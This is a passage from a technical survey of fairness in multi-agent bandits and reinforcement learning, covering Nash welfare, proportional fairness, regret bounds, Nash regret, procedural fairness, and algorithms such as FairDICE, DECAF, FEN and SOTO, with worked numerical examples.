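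Optimism makes the learner explore. An option with few trials has wide margins, so its optimistic estimates are high and the learner tries it. Either it turns out to be good or its estimates fall. The proof also uses optimism to bound the regret. If every U is at least the true mean, the optimistic value of p* is at least F(p*), and the policy from step 4 has an optimistic value at least as high. The regret in a round is then at most the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 changes by no more than the sum of the changes in its factors, so small margins mean a small overestimate. The main part of each margin shrinks as 1/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is about 2√T.

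Hossain and colleagues had already reached regret of order √T with an upper-confidence-bound algorithm. No algorithm can improve on that rate, because with one agent the problem is an ordinary bandit. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. But their algorithm added the uncertainty bonus to the product as a separate term, and it was unclear whether anyone could compute the resulting policy efficiently. Jones and colleagues added the margins to the utilities themselves, so Step 4 amounts to maximising a sum of logarithms, which standard convex optimisation can do. Their regret is of order √(NKT) + NK, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

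These bounds on regret are weak evidence of fairness when there are many agents, because the product of many utilities is tiny. If the best policy gives each of ten agents a utility of 0.5, the product is about 0.001. A policy that left one agent with nothing in every round would have a regret of only 977 after a million rounds, which is less than √T (1,000). Jones and colleagues use this in their proof. When many agents fall well short of the maximum reward, the product is close to zero under any policy the algorithm might pick, so those rounds add almost nothing to the regret.

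### Why the geometric mean is harder to learn

Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, measured regret by Nash welfare, defined as the geometric mean of agents' utilities. Doubling every utility doubles the geometric mean but multiplies the product of ten agents' utilities by 1,024. When mean rewards are fixed, the same policy maximizes both, but the regret from choosing a worse policy differs.

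For two or more agents, the regret of their algorithm is of order K^(2/N) T^((N−1)/N), up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that doesn't grow with T. The dependence on T is thus √T for two agents, T^(2/3) for three and T^0.9 for ten. They also proved that no algorithm can improve this dependence.

The cause is the slope of the geometric mean near zero. If all other agents have utility 1 and one has utility u, Nash welfare is u^(1/N), whose slope is

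(1/N) u^(−(N−1)/N).

The slope of Nash welfare with respect to one agent's utility u grows without limit as u approaches zero. With ten agents, if the other nine each have utility 1, raising u from zero to one millionth raises Nash welfare from 0 to about 0.25, while the product of utilities rises only to 0.000001. A learner therefore has to detect extremely small differences in utility near zero.

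Zhang and colleagues built their lower bound on such a case. All agents but one get 1 from every option. The remaining agent gets an average of K/T from one hidden option and nothing from the others. With ten options and a million rounds, that average is 1 in 100,000. If the hidden option gives this agent either 1 or nothing each time, trying all options equally produces about one success in the whole run, too few to identify the option reliably. The learner can do little better than keep mixing the options equally. With ten agents, Nash welfare is then about 0.25 per round instead of the optimal 0.32, and the regret after a million rounds is about 65,000.

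For a million rounds, T^0.9 is about 251,000, but this doesn't predict the loss, because T^0.9 is only a growth rate and the lower bound also contains a factor that falls as 1/N³. The exponent is more useful for judging how slowly extra experience helps. At a rate of T^0.9, halving the average loss per round takes 1,024 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at √T.

The algorithm follows the five steps above, but with a longer initial phase and a margin of roughly √(mL/n) instead of √((1 − m)L/n). This margin is narrowest when the average reward m is close to zero, where the geometric mean is most sensitive. With ordinary margins that ignore m, the same analysis would give a weaker regret bound, of order T^0.95 for ten agents.

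Most applications should be easier than the worst case. If every option gives every agent at least some fixed positive utility, the slope stays bounded, and the same proof gives regret of order √T. The zero point therefore affects learning as well as the allocation. Measuring utility from a guaranteed minimum, as Yaïche and colleagues do for data networks, brings utilities closer to zero and makes fair policies harder to learn.

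### What the learner gets to see

The results so far assume fixed mean rewards. Zhang and colleagues also studied utilities that change arbitrarily from round to round, and compared the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight. They took the geometric mean of each round's utilities instead of the long-run means. They proved that if the learner sees only the rewards of the option it picked, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

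Their proof uses two agents and two options. The second agent always gets 1, and the first agent's rewards follow one of two patterns.

| First agent's reward | Probability in pattern 1 | Probability in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither option pays | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Only option 1 pays | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Only option 2 pays | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both pay | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In both patterns, option 1 gives a reward 40% of the time and option 2 gives one 50% of the time, so the learner can't tell the patterns apart from its observations. If the learner picks option 1 with probability p, Nash welfare in a round is √p when only option 1 gives a reward and √(1 − p) when only option 2 does. The best p is 0.2 in the first pattern but about 0.31 in the second. Any policy loses at least 1/500 per round in one of them.

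The impossibility holds even when rewards come from a fixed distribution, with no adversary choosing them. It arises because fairness is required within each round. If the geometric mean were applied to agents' long-run mean rewards instead, always picking option 2 would be best under both patterns. A planner who cares about what agents get over time can therefore avoid the impossibility when the reward distribution is fixed.

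Learning becomes possible again if the learner sees the utilities that every option would have produced, as a base station does when all phones report their channels. Zhang and colleagues gave an algorithm with regret of order √(KT log T), regardless of the number of agents. In each round it chooses the policy that maximizes a score based on the slopes of welfare in earlier rounds plus a bonus proportional to Σₖ ln pₖ, which keeps every option's probability above zero. The infinite slopes don't invalidate the regret bound because the analysis multiplies each option's slope by its probability, and concavity keeps the sum of these products at or below 1. The method works for any concave welfare function that never falls when an agent's utility rises. A second algorithm, specific to Nash welfare, has a better bound when options far outnumber agents. If at least one agent is indifferent between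 all options in every round, regret can be as low as order log T.

Sometimes the learner sees no rewards, only which of two options each user prefers. In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) assume that every user has a favourite that beats each other option more than half the time. They define an option's utility as twice the probability that the user prefers it to that favourite, so the favourite scores 1. They prove that regret in the product of utilities must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), and give two algorithms that match this rate up to logarithmic factors. Learning is slow because measuring an option's utility for a user requires showing it beside that user's favourite, which may be worthless to everyone else. This utility measures how consistently a user prefers one option to another, which may differ from how much the choice matters to the user.

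In *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), the learner can test some options before it decides, but more testing takes away a larger fraction of welfare. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) covers rewards with several components that agents weigh differently. Problems in which each choice also changes the situation for later rounds need the methods in the next section.

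### Nash regret: fairness across rounds

A similar name refers to a different problem. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider a clinical trial in which each round brings a new patient and the learner gives that patient one of k drugs. Each drug has a single mean benefit, the same for all patients. If μ* is the best drug's mean and μ(t) is the mean of the drug given in round t, *Nash regret* is

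μ* − (∏ₜ E[μ(t)])^(1/T).

Here the geometric mean runs over patients treated at different times, whereas in the multi-agent bandit it runs over agents who experience the same round. The same drug is best for every patient, so Nash regret measures how fairly the learner spreads the burden of finding that drug, not how it resolves a conflict like the one between A and B. If a tenth of the patients get a drug worth 0.01 and the rest get one worth 1, the average benefit is 0.90, but the geometric mean is only 0.63.

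The ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm can do very badly by this measure. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) recounts an example with two drugs, whose mean benefits are 1 and (2e)^(−T), where T is the number of patients. The algorithm tries each drug once, so one patient is certain to get the nearly worthless drug. That patient pulls the geometric mean down to about 0.18, however many others get the good drug. Drawing lots at the start solves the problem, because each of the first two patients then has an expected benefit of at least 1/2, which barely lowers the geometric mean of a long trial.

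Barman and colleagues therefore start with a phase of random choices, then use margins that are narrow for drugs with low average benefits. Their Nash regret is of order √(k log T/T). This is an average per patient, so it corresponds to a total of about √(kT log T), almost the same as for ordinary regret. Sarkar and colleagues showed that the special margins are unnecessary. Continuing the random phase until some drug is clearly beneficial, then switching to the ordinary algorithm, gives nearly the same rate. Their method also works when individual patients are harmed, as long as no drug is harmful on average. They extended it to other power means, which correspond to other values of α in the alpha-fair family. As the objective approaches max-min fairness, their guarantee no longer gives a useful bound, since some early patient has to take a drug that nobody has tested.

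In *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026) study options described by d features, with a mean reward that is linear in those features. They achieve Nash regret of order d/√T, improving on a previous bound that grew as d^(5/4). In the initial phase, their method uses about half of its choices to gather information. It uses the other half to protect welfare, drawing options from a distribution whose expected reward is at least 1/(d + 1) of the best option's.

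Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, questions this definition of Nash regret. Drawing lots gives each patient a fair chance, but somebody still gets the bad drug, and a trial runs only once. Ghosh therefore takes the geometric mean over the drugs given in one run, then averages over possible runs. A single use of a drug with zero mean makes the geometric mean zero, so any guarantee has to assume that every drug's mean is above some positive floor. If the planner can ensure this by ruling out worthless drugs in advance, Nash regret under this stricter measure still shrinks at the rate √(k/T), up to logarithmic factors, both on average and with high probability in a single run.

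### Equal say instead of fair outcomes

All these methods judge a policy by what agents get. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that fairness also depends on who influences the decision. They cite psychology research in which people valued having a voice even when it didn't improve their outcome. In one example, a court dismissed a woman's traffic case, but she left angry because the judge had not heard her evidence.

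Caiata and colleagues call a policy *procedurally fair* if its probability can be divided equally among the N agents, with each agent's 1/N going entirely to that agent's favourite options. An agent's *decision share* is the total probability the policy gives to its favourites. When agents have several favourites, Caiata and colleagues choose the procedurally fair policy that maximises the product of decision shares. This policy is in the core when decision shares replace utilities.

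They prove that equal say can be incompatible with equal utilities and with the largest total utility. Options A and B from the start of this section are an instance of their example. Equal say requires picking A half the time, equal utilities require picking it a third of the time, and the largest total requires always picking it. The policy that maximizes Nash welfare, the product of utilities, also picks A half the time, so it gives equal say in this example.

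They disagree when agents have good second choices. In another example from Caiata and colleagues, option 1 gives two agents utilities of (1, 0) and option 2 gives them (0.99, 1). Maximising the product of utilities always picks option 2, so the first agent never gets its favourite. Caiata and colleagues regard this as a failure of representation. A defender of Nash welfare can reply that equal say would raise the first agent's utility from 0.99 to 0.995 and halve the second agent's, from 1 to 0.5.

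The objection is stronger when there is a compromise option. Suppose each of two agents has a favourite option worth 1 to it and nothing to the other, and a third option is worth 0.9 to both. Equal say never selects the third option and gives each agent 0.5 on average, while maximising Nash welfare always selects it and gives each agent 0.9. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they treat representation as valuable in itself. That position is hard to defend when every agent would give up its say for the better outcome.

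They also compared policies on 7,776 artificial problems with known mean rewards, using scores from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Equal say | Equality of outcomes | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Largest Nash welfare | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Utilitarian | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Equal say lowers total utility only slightly in these averages, but the loss can be larger when preferences conflict. On a problem built from 50 real voters' rankings of four candidates, the equal-say policy reached 90% of the largest total, compared with 99% for the policy with the largest Nash welfare. High equality scores also mean little, since even the utilitarian policy gets 0.97 on the artificial problems.

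Equal say has practical advantages that don't depend on the argument about legitimacy. It uses only each agent's favourite, so errors in measuring the other utilities don't matter. If each agent has a single favourite and the planner asks agents to report theirs, no agent can gain by lying, because a false report would only move its share of the probability to an option it likes less. Like proportional fairness, equal say guarantees each agent at least 1/N of the most it could get.

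But learning favourites by trial can be slow. Caiata and colleagues keep a list for each agent of options that could still be its favourite, and shorten the lists as evidence accumulates. They measure regret by the number of rounds in which some agent's list is wrong. Their bound on regret contains a term that grows as the gap between a favourite and the next best option shrinks. With the settings in their experiment, halving the gap multiplies that term by about seven. So the algorithm may need the most trials to settle differences that hardly affect anyone's utility, such as the first agent's choice between 1 and 0.99. Inferring favourites from rewards also doesn't give agents a hearing, which is what the woman in the traffic case wanted.

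The disagreement is partly about what utility should measure. Caiata and colleagues compute their policy by defining each agent's utility as its decision share and maximising Nash welfare, which gives agents equal say. Decision shares are a reasonable measure when taking part matters in itself, as in public budgeting, but measured rewards are more suitable when agents care mainly about results, as with data rates or medical treatment.

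## Learning one policy that serves several agents

In many allocation problems, unlike in a bandit, each choice affects which options are available later. For example, where a delivery van goes now determines which orders it can reach next. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical company whose software learns to maximise completed deliveries and underserves customers who are hard to reach. When the engineers raise the reward for serving those customers, the software underserves others instead.

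The standard model for such problems is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Here, each step also gives a separate reward to each of N agents. An agent's *return* is the total reward it collects in one run, or *episode*, often with later rewards discounted. Its value Vᵢ is its expected return under a policy. A single central learner chooses all the actions, though the agents' interests may conflict.

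### Where the logarithm goes

When returns are random, "maximise the sum of logarithms" can mean several things. Suppose two agents share one unit of reward per step for 100 steps. A policy could flip a coin at the start and give the winner everything, let the agents take turns, or split every unit equally. Each agent's expected return is 50 in all three cases.

| Policy | Sum of log values | Expected sum of log returns | Sum of log rewards over all steps |
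|---|---|---|---|
| One coin flip for everything | 7.8 | minus infinity | minus infinity |
| Taking turns | 7.8 | 7.8 | minus infinity |
| Splitting every unit | 7.8 | 7.8 | −139 |

Taking the logarithm of values makes the coin flip as good as any other policy. Taking the expected logarithm of returns rules it out, because some agent gets nothing in every episode. Taking the logarithm of each step's reward also rules out taking turns, because it requires fairness at every step. Any standard algorithm can maximise this third objective, since the logarithm of a reward is just another reward.

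Only the first objective gives proportional fairness in values. A learner can choose between two policies at random before an episode begins, so the achievable values form a convex set and Kelly's condition applies. But the result may be fair only on average. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends the logarithm of values when a policy will run many times and rewards accumulate, and the expected logarithm when a single run matters most. Ghosh's objection to Nash regret concerned the same choice.

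### Why the usual recursion fails

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, in which the best value from a state is the immediate reward plus the expected best value from the next state, for whichever action makes that sum largest. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the end and consider only what can happen from the current state onward. Adding up the agents' rewards preserves this property, but taking logarithms of their totals destroys it, because ln(a + b) is not ln a + ln b. The value of a future reward then depends on the rest of that agent's total.

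When the objective is the expected sum of log returns, the best action can depend on what each agent has already received. Suppose a final choice gives either 2 units to agent 1 or 1 unit to agent 2. Maximizing the sum of logs is the same as maximizing the product of the agents' totals. If both agents have 1 unit so far, the first option is better, since 3 × 1 is more than 1 × 2. If they have 10 and 2, the second is better, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example and restores the Bellman recursion by adding the agents' running totals to the state. The reward at each step is then the increase in welfare. Adding the totals can make the state space enormous. Ten agents who each receive 0 or 1 in each of 100 steps can have about 10²⁰ combinations of totals.

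When the objective is the sum of the logs of the agents' values, the best action doesn't depend on past rewards, but it can depend on what happens in other possible episodes. Suppose each episode visits either state A or state B, with equal probability. In A, agent 1 receives one unit whatever the learner does. In B, the learner gives one unit to either agent. If it gives the unit to agent 1 with probability p, the agents' values are (1 + p)/2 and (1 − p)/2. Their product is largest at p = 0, so the learner should always give the unit in B to agent 2. Working backwards from B alone would instead give each agent a one-half chance, because it ignores what agent 1 receives in A.

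The two objectives also differ in how much memory they require. In an example from Fan and colleagues, adapted here to ten users, a randomly chosen user receives a unit of reward. The learner then picks one user to leave out and gives a unit to each of the other nine. If the learner remembers who received the first unit, it can leave that user out, and everyone ends up with one. A policy that sees only the current state has to guess, and in 90% of episodes one user gets nothing, so its expected Nash welfare is 0.1 instead of 1. But if it guesses uniformly, every user's value is still 1, so it does as well as the policy with memory when the objective uses the logarithm of values.

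Fan and colleagues proved that expected Nash welfare is also hard to maximise. If each state presents one indivisible good and each action gives it to a different agent, finding the best policy is as hard as maximising Nash welfare over indivisible goods. If the objective uses the logarithm of values instead, the task in the same environment is to find a fair lottery over the goods, which is much easier.

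Welfare Q-Learning is a practical method that estimates each agent's future reward for every state and action. It adds these estimates to the rewards each agent has already received, then picks the action that gives the highest welfare. In two simulated grid worlds, it reached higher average Nash welfare than both the best policy with fixed weights on agents' rewards and the best rotation between policies that each favour one agent. In one of these worlds, the learner collects gold, gems and swords. Raising the reward for swords there made the fixed-weight policy switch from neglecting swords to neglecting gems, while Welfare Q-Learning kept roughly the same balance.

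The paper's proof that the estimates always converge has a gap. It assumes that each update brings any two tables of estimates closer together. Suppose one table lists (2.01, 1) and (1, 2) for two actions, and another lists (2, 1) and (1, 2.01). The tables differ by only 0.01, but maximising the product selects the first action in one and the second in the other, so the selected estimates differ by about 1. Even when the estimates converge, Fan and colleagues don't guarantee an optimal policy.

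### A convex programme over state-action frequencies

The logarithm of values has an efficient solution that avoids the recursion. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, replace the policy with the frequencies it produces. Let qₕ(s, a) be the probability that the learner is in state s at step h and takes action a. If agent i's reward there is rᵢₕ(s, a), the programme is to

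maximise Σᵢ ln [Σ rᵢₕ(s, a) qₕ(s, a)],

where the inner sum runs over all steps, states and actions. The frequencies must be non-negative and match the starting probabilities at the first step. At every later step, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

Σₐ qₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) qₕ₋₁(s′, a′),

where the right-hand sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. Each value is linear in the frequencies, and so are the constraints, so the problem is convex. Dividing qₕ(s, a) by the total frequency of state s at step h gives the probability with which the policy should choose action a there.

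When the starting states are A and B, the frequencies of the two actions in B must add up to 1/2. The programme handles both branches at once and assigns all of that 1/2 to agent 2.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *FairDICE* that with a single state, the programme resembles that of Eisenberg and Gale. In their example, one action gives two agents rewards of 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3 and 1. If the first action has probability p, the product of the agents' values is (3 − 2p)(1 + 3p). This is largest at p = 7/12, where the values are about 1.83 and 2.75.

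The example also shows why searching over fixed weights can fail. Even the right weights determine only which actions a fair policy may use, not how often it should use them. The multipliers in the programme are the reciprocals of the values, about 0.55 and 0.36. Using these as weights gives both actions a weighted reward of exactly 2, so every policy maximises the weighted sum, including those that always choose the same action.

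### Learning an unknown environment

The programme requires the rewards and transition probabilities. When these are unknown, Ju and colleagues use optimism, as in the bandit algorithms. Before each episode, their algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the average reward and the observed transition frequencies for every state and action.
2. Put a margin for uncertainty around each estimate.
3. Raise every reward estimate to the top of its range.
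4. Find the frequencies with the largest sum of log values, allowing any transition probabilities within their ranges.
5. Run the resulting policy for one episode.

Step 4 multiplies unknown transition probabilities by unknown frequencies, so it looks non-convex. Ju and colleagues treat each product as a single variable, the frequency with which the learner is in state s, takes action a and arrives in state s′. The range for each transition probability then becomes a pair of linear constraints.

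The regret here is the shortfall in the sum of log values, added up over K episodes. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, its main term is of order

(1/ε) H² N S √(AK),

up to logarithmic factors. (The paper's introduction has N² in place of N, but the theorem has N.) The proof assumes that every observed reward is at least ε/H, so every agent's value is at least ε. The slope of ln V is then at most 1/ε, which keeps small errors in value from becoming huge errors in the objective.

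This assumption excludes many allocation problems, in which serving one agent at a given step leaves the others with nothing. The bound is also loose. With two agents, ten states, two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the bound on average loss falls below 1 only after about 800 million episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is therefore better evidence that learning eventually succeeds than of how long it takes. In small, randomly generated environments, Ju and colleagues did observe regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes.

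An earlier paper, *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022), bounded regret in the plain product of values, and its bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ju and colleagues point out that the two bounds aren't comparable, because the product of N values can be as large as H^N. An exponential bound on the product's error therefore doesn't mean that the fair policy is exponentially harder to learn.

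### Learning from recorded data

When experimenting is too risky or expensive, the learner has only records of past decisions. Optimism is then dangerous, because the learner cannot test an action that looks good by luck. Ju and colleagues' offline version lowers each reward estimate by its margin and by a further amount for uncertain transitions, then solves the programme once. The loss is at most proportional to the uncertainty along the truly fair policy's path, so the records must cover what a fair policy would do but can be poor elsewhere. Every agent's value must also stay above ε after the reductions, which is unlikely when data are scarce.

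To handle scarce data, FairDICE subtracts from its objective a penalty of strength β for frequencies that depart from those in the records. It learns one multiplier per agent along with the policy. Because the penalty breaks ties between policies, fixing the weights at the right multipliers recovers the fair policy. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 300 random trajectories in a grid of four rooms with three goals, each treated as a separate agent. Maximising the sum of log values gave a total of 0.082, against 0.086 under the utilitarian objective, and raised Jain's index from 0.50 to almost 1.

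A programming error invalidates the published results on simulated robots. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that the software gave every recorded action the same weight, so it only imitated the records. This also explains why β seemed not to matter. The original authors confirmed the error. In the corrected version, most values of β gave worse results than imitation, although one robot task improved substantially. The grid results did replicate.

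Biased records remained a problem. When 80% of the recorded visits in the grid went to one goal, Jain's index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 when the records were balanced. In a simulated society of 100 people, the method came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions but failed when it learned from unfair ones.

Adema and colleagues also found that some negative rewards are harmless, because the logarithm applies only to expected returns, which can be positive even when some episodes have negative returns. An objective based on expected log returns would not allow this. *AETDICE* (2026) handles both objectives in a single offline framework, so the choice between them need not depend on which one the software supports.

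### Dividing each gradient by a value

The convex programme has a variable for every combination of step, state and action, which is too many for large problems. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) aims to maximise concave functions of state-action frequencies without a separate variable for each combination. But its objective adds up a separate function for each step, whereas the logarithm of a value depends on all steps together, so it doesn't directly cover proportional fairness over an episode. It also assumes bounded slopes, which for a logarithm again requires a floor on values.

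A *policy gradient* method is more flexible. It represents the policy by a neural network or another formula with adjustable parameters, and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the objective fastest. For the sum of log values, Ju and colleagues derive this direction from the chain rule:

∇ Σᵢ ln Vᵢ = Σᵢ ∇Vᵢ / Vᵢ.

The formula divides each agent's gradient by that agent's current value, just as Kelly's condition divides each change in utility by the old utility. Using it is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of Σᵢ rᵢ/Vᵢ, provided the learner keeps updating the values in the denominators.

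Suppose two agents share one unit of a resource, which the first turns into value at rate 10 and the second at rate 1. If the first agent's share is x, the values are 10x and 1 − x. The utilitarian gradient is 10 − 1 = 9 for every x, so the first agent ends up with everything. The fair gradient is

10/(10x) − 1/(1 − x),

which is zero at x = 1/2.

The learner must estimate both ∇Vᵢ and Vᵢ from sampled episodes. Ju and colleagues divide one average by the other, which generally gives a biased estimate, although they call it unbiased. With a single episode, the agent's return appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The remaining term averages zero, so the updates don't improve the policy on average. Using many episodes per update reduces the bias. Another remedy is to divide by a running average of earlier returns, much as the wireless scheduler divides each rate by θᵢ.

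### What a constant inside the logarithm does

Programmers often replace ln V with ln(V + λ), where λ is a small positive constant, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Fan and colleagues do this in their experiments. For the agents with rates 10 and 1, the resulting shift in the zero point changes the objective to

ln(10x + λ) + ln(1 − x + λ),

which is largest at x = 0.5 + 0.45λ, until x reaches 1.

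| Constant λ | First agent's share | Second agent's share | Product of true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 2.48 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| 10/9 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The constant λ acts as if each agent already had λ units of value. With λ = 1, that is worth a tenth of the resource to the first agent but all of it to the second, so the objective treats the second as needing almost nothing. If the first agent's value were measured in units ten times as large, the same constant would leave the split at one half. When λ is much larger than the values, ln(V + λ) is close to ln λ + V/λ, and the objective becomes nearly utilitarian.

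Adding ε/H to every reward to satisfy Ju and colleagues' assumption has the same effect, since it replaces V with V + ε. It is safer to give each agent its own constant, such as 1% of the most it could get, which keeps the split at one half in this example. Repeating the training with a smaller constant also shows whether the constant is responsible for the result.

Constants affect evaluation as well as training. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses an offset of 5 when it computes Nash welfare in simulated games. In one game, choosing the training method by Nash welfare instead of total harvest raised Nash welfare from 65 to 270 and lowered the harvest by only 4%, from 1,405 apples to 1,353. The offset matters a great deal for an agent whose return is close to zero, even though it is small compared with 270.

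### A central arbitrator with learned evaluations

The combinations of agents' actions soon become too numerous for a central learner to consider them all. *DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) instead has each agent use a neural network to estimate the long-term value of its own possible actions. A central arbitrator then assigns one action to each agent by solving an integer programme that maximises the sum of these estimates without exceeding the available resources.

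Fairness enters through the estimates. After each step, the system calculates how much a fairness measure has changed and divides that change among the agents as an extra reward. A weight β between 0 and 1 sets the balance between fairness and ordinary reward. Kumar and Yeoh compare three ways to learn the estimates:

- Joint optimisation trains one network on the weighted sum of both rewards.
- Split optimisation trains separate networks for fairness and ordinary reward, so an operator can change β after training.
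- Fair-only optimisation keeps an existing model of ordinary reward and trains only the fairness network.

The main experiments use the variance of agents' accumulated rewards as the fairness measure, but Kumar and Yeoh also scored the trained policies on other measures, including the sum of logarithms. They compared these policies with two earlier methods: FEN, in which a controller decides when each agent acts fairly or greedily, and SOTO, which combines self-interested and team-oriented policies.

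Two of the five test environments show the trade-off clearly. In the job environment, four agents compete for one job over 100 steps, and an agent can take the job only after the previous holder has left it empty for a step. In the "Matthew" environment, ten agents compete for three resources at a time, and each resource an agent collects makes it faster at reaching the next.

| Method | Job: total | Job: worst-off agent | Job: sum of logs | Matthew: total | Matthew: worst-off agent | Matthew: sum of logs |
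|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, joint | 96.3 | 21.8 | 12.7 | 140.0 | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| DECAF, split | 95.8 | 22.2 | 12.7 | 108.1 | 8.9 | 23.4 |
| SOTO, trained on alpha-fairness | 94.4 | 3.5 | −7.4 | 42.8 | 1.7 | 12.5 |
| FEN | 99.9 | 0 | −35.3 | 47.4 | 0.4 | −29.0 |

Under FEN, one agent keeps the job for almost the whole episode. Under DECAF, the agents share it, which reduces the total by about 4% because the job is empty during each handover. In the Matthew environment, split optimisation has a lower total than joint optimisation but a higher sum of logarithms.

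FEN's score of −35.3 is finite even though its worst-off agent got nothing, so the calculation must have used some floor above zero. Lowering that floor by a factor of a thousand would subtract 6.9 from the score for each agent with nothing, so the score shows that FEN was unfair, but its size means little.

FEN and SOTO assume that agents act independently, so Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them to an arbitrator with resource limits, which favours DECAF in the comparison. However, they gave both methods five times as many training steps.

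Results were more mixed when Kumar and Yeoh trained DECAF on the sum of logarithms itself. It still beat the earlier methods in many cases, but SOTO was competitive in the job environment and in a grid version of it, where some DECAF models did worse. This is probably because every agent receives an equal share of the change in the sum, so it learns little from its reward about whether its own action helped. With variance, each agent's reward depends on its own distance from the average. DECAF also takes logarithms of what agents have accumulated during an episode, so it aims at fairness within episodes, not just in values.

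Variance is easier to learn from but a poor substitute for proportional fairness. It depends on the units of utility, and it is zero when everyone has nothing. Kumar and Yeoh start agents with small random holdings to keep training from settling on that outcome.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* that combining efficiency and equality in one number hides which agents do badly. They instead maximise total reward subject to a limit on inequality. Their method calculates how far each agent's outcome lies outside a tolerance band around the mean, then measures how unevenly these deviations are spread across agents. In two cooperative games, the method reduced this unevenness while keeping total reward about the same.

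But the measure ignores whether an agent is above or below the mean. If two agents receive 0 and 10, both are 5 away from the mean, so their deviations are equal and the measured inequality is zero. The same happens if half the agents in a larger group split everything equally. Nguyen and colleagues suggest separating deviations above the mean from those below it, which would fix this. Even then, the method would favor near-equal allocations, which proportional fairness doesn't require. In the two-link network, the long flow's proportionally fair rate is 40% below the mean, so a narrow band would rule it out.

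## Training separate agents towards a shared fair objective

The previous section's methods rely on a central learner, or on an arbitrator that assigns every action. Warehouse robots and traffic lights often have to act on what each can observe, so each learns its own policy. But the other agents change their behaviour while one agent learns, so an action that used to earn a high reward may stop earning one. An agent that learns only from its own reward also has little incentive to do work that mostly benefits others. The main remedy is to change what each agent learns to maximise.

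### Two early methods

In 2019, Jiang and Lu, in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced FEN, which gives each agent an artificial reward of

(ū/M) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|).

Here uᵢ is agent i's average reward so far, ū is the average across agents, M is the largest reward available in one step, and ε is a small positive number. The numerator rewards efficiency, and the denominator penalises any distance from the average. With ε = 0.1, an agent 20% above or below the average gets a third of the artificial reward of an agent exactly at the average. Agents can estimate ū without a central computer by repeatedly averaging their estimates with those of their neighbours.

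A single policy had trouble learning to meet both aims, so each agent has a controller that chooses among several sub-policies every few steps. One sub-policy maximises the agent's own reward. The others learn varied behaviours that the controller can tell apart, and the controller learns when to use each.

FEN is designed for equality, not proportional fairness. Jiang and Lu proved that its optimal policies use all the resources and give every agent the same utility. For the two agents who turn a shared resource into value at rates of 10 and 1, that utility is about 0.91 each, whereas proportional fairness gives them 5 and 0.5.

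*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) describes SOTO, a method that trains agents to maximize a welfare function chosen by the designer. The method can pursue proportional fairness directly if that function is the sum of the logarithms of the agents' values. Each agent has a self-oriented neural network, trained to raise the agent's own value, and a team-oriented one, trained to raise welfare. The team-oriented network's inputs include the action probabilities that the self-oriented network outputs and estimates of the neighbours' values, so it can copy the self-oriented network when the agent is behind its neighbours. Agents begin training by acting only on the self-oriented network, then gradually switch to the team-oriented one, completing the switch halfway through training.

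In the "Matthew" environment from the previous section, SOTO achieved a higher total and a better result for the worst-off agent than training one network per agent on the same welfare function. It did worse when the self-oriented network had random parameters, so the benefit came from what that network had learned and not just from its size. Zimmer and colleagues used alpha-fairness with α = 0.9, which is close to proportional fairness. Rewards were negative in the traffic-light and data-centre environments, so they couldn't apply it directly there and instead used a weighted sum that favours the worst-off.

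### How much altruism makes cooperation stable

Neither method specifies how much each agent has to care about the others. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, from February 2026, makes this a parameter. Agent i maximises

ln uᵢ + c Σⱼ≠ᵢ ln uⱼ,

where c is the *altruism weight*. At c = 0 the agent considers only itself, and at c = 1 all agents maximise the same sum of logarithms, the proportional fairness objective.

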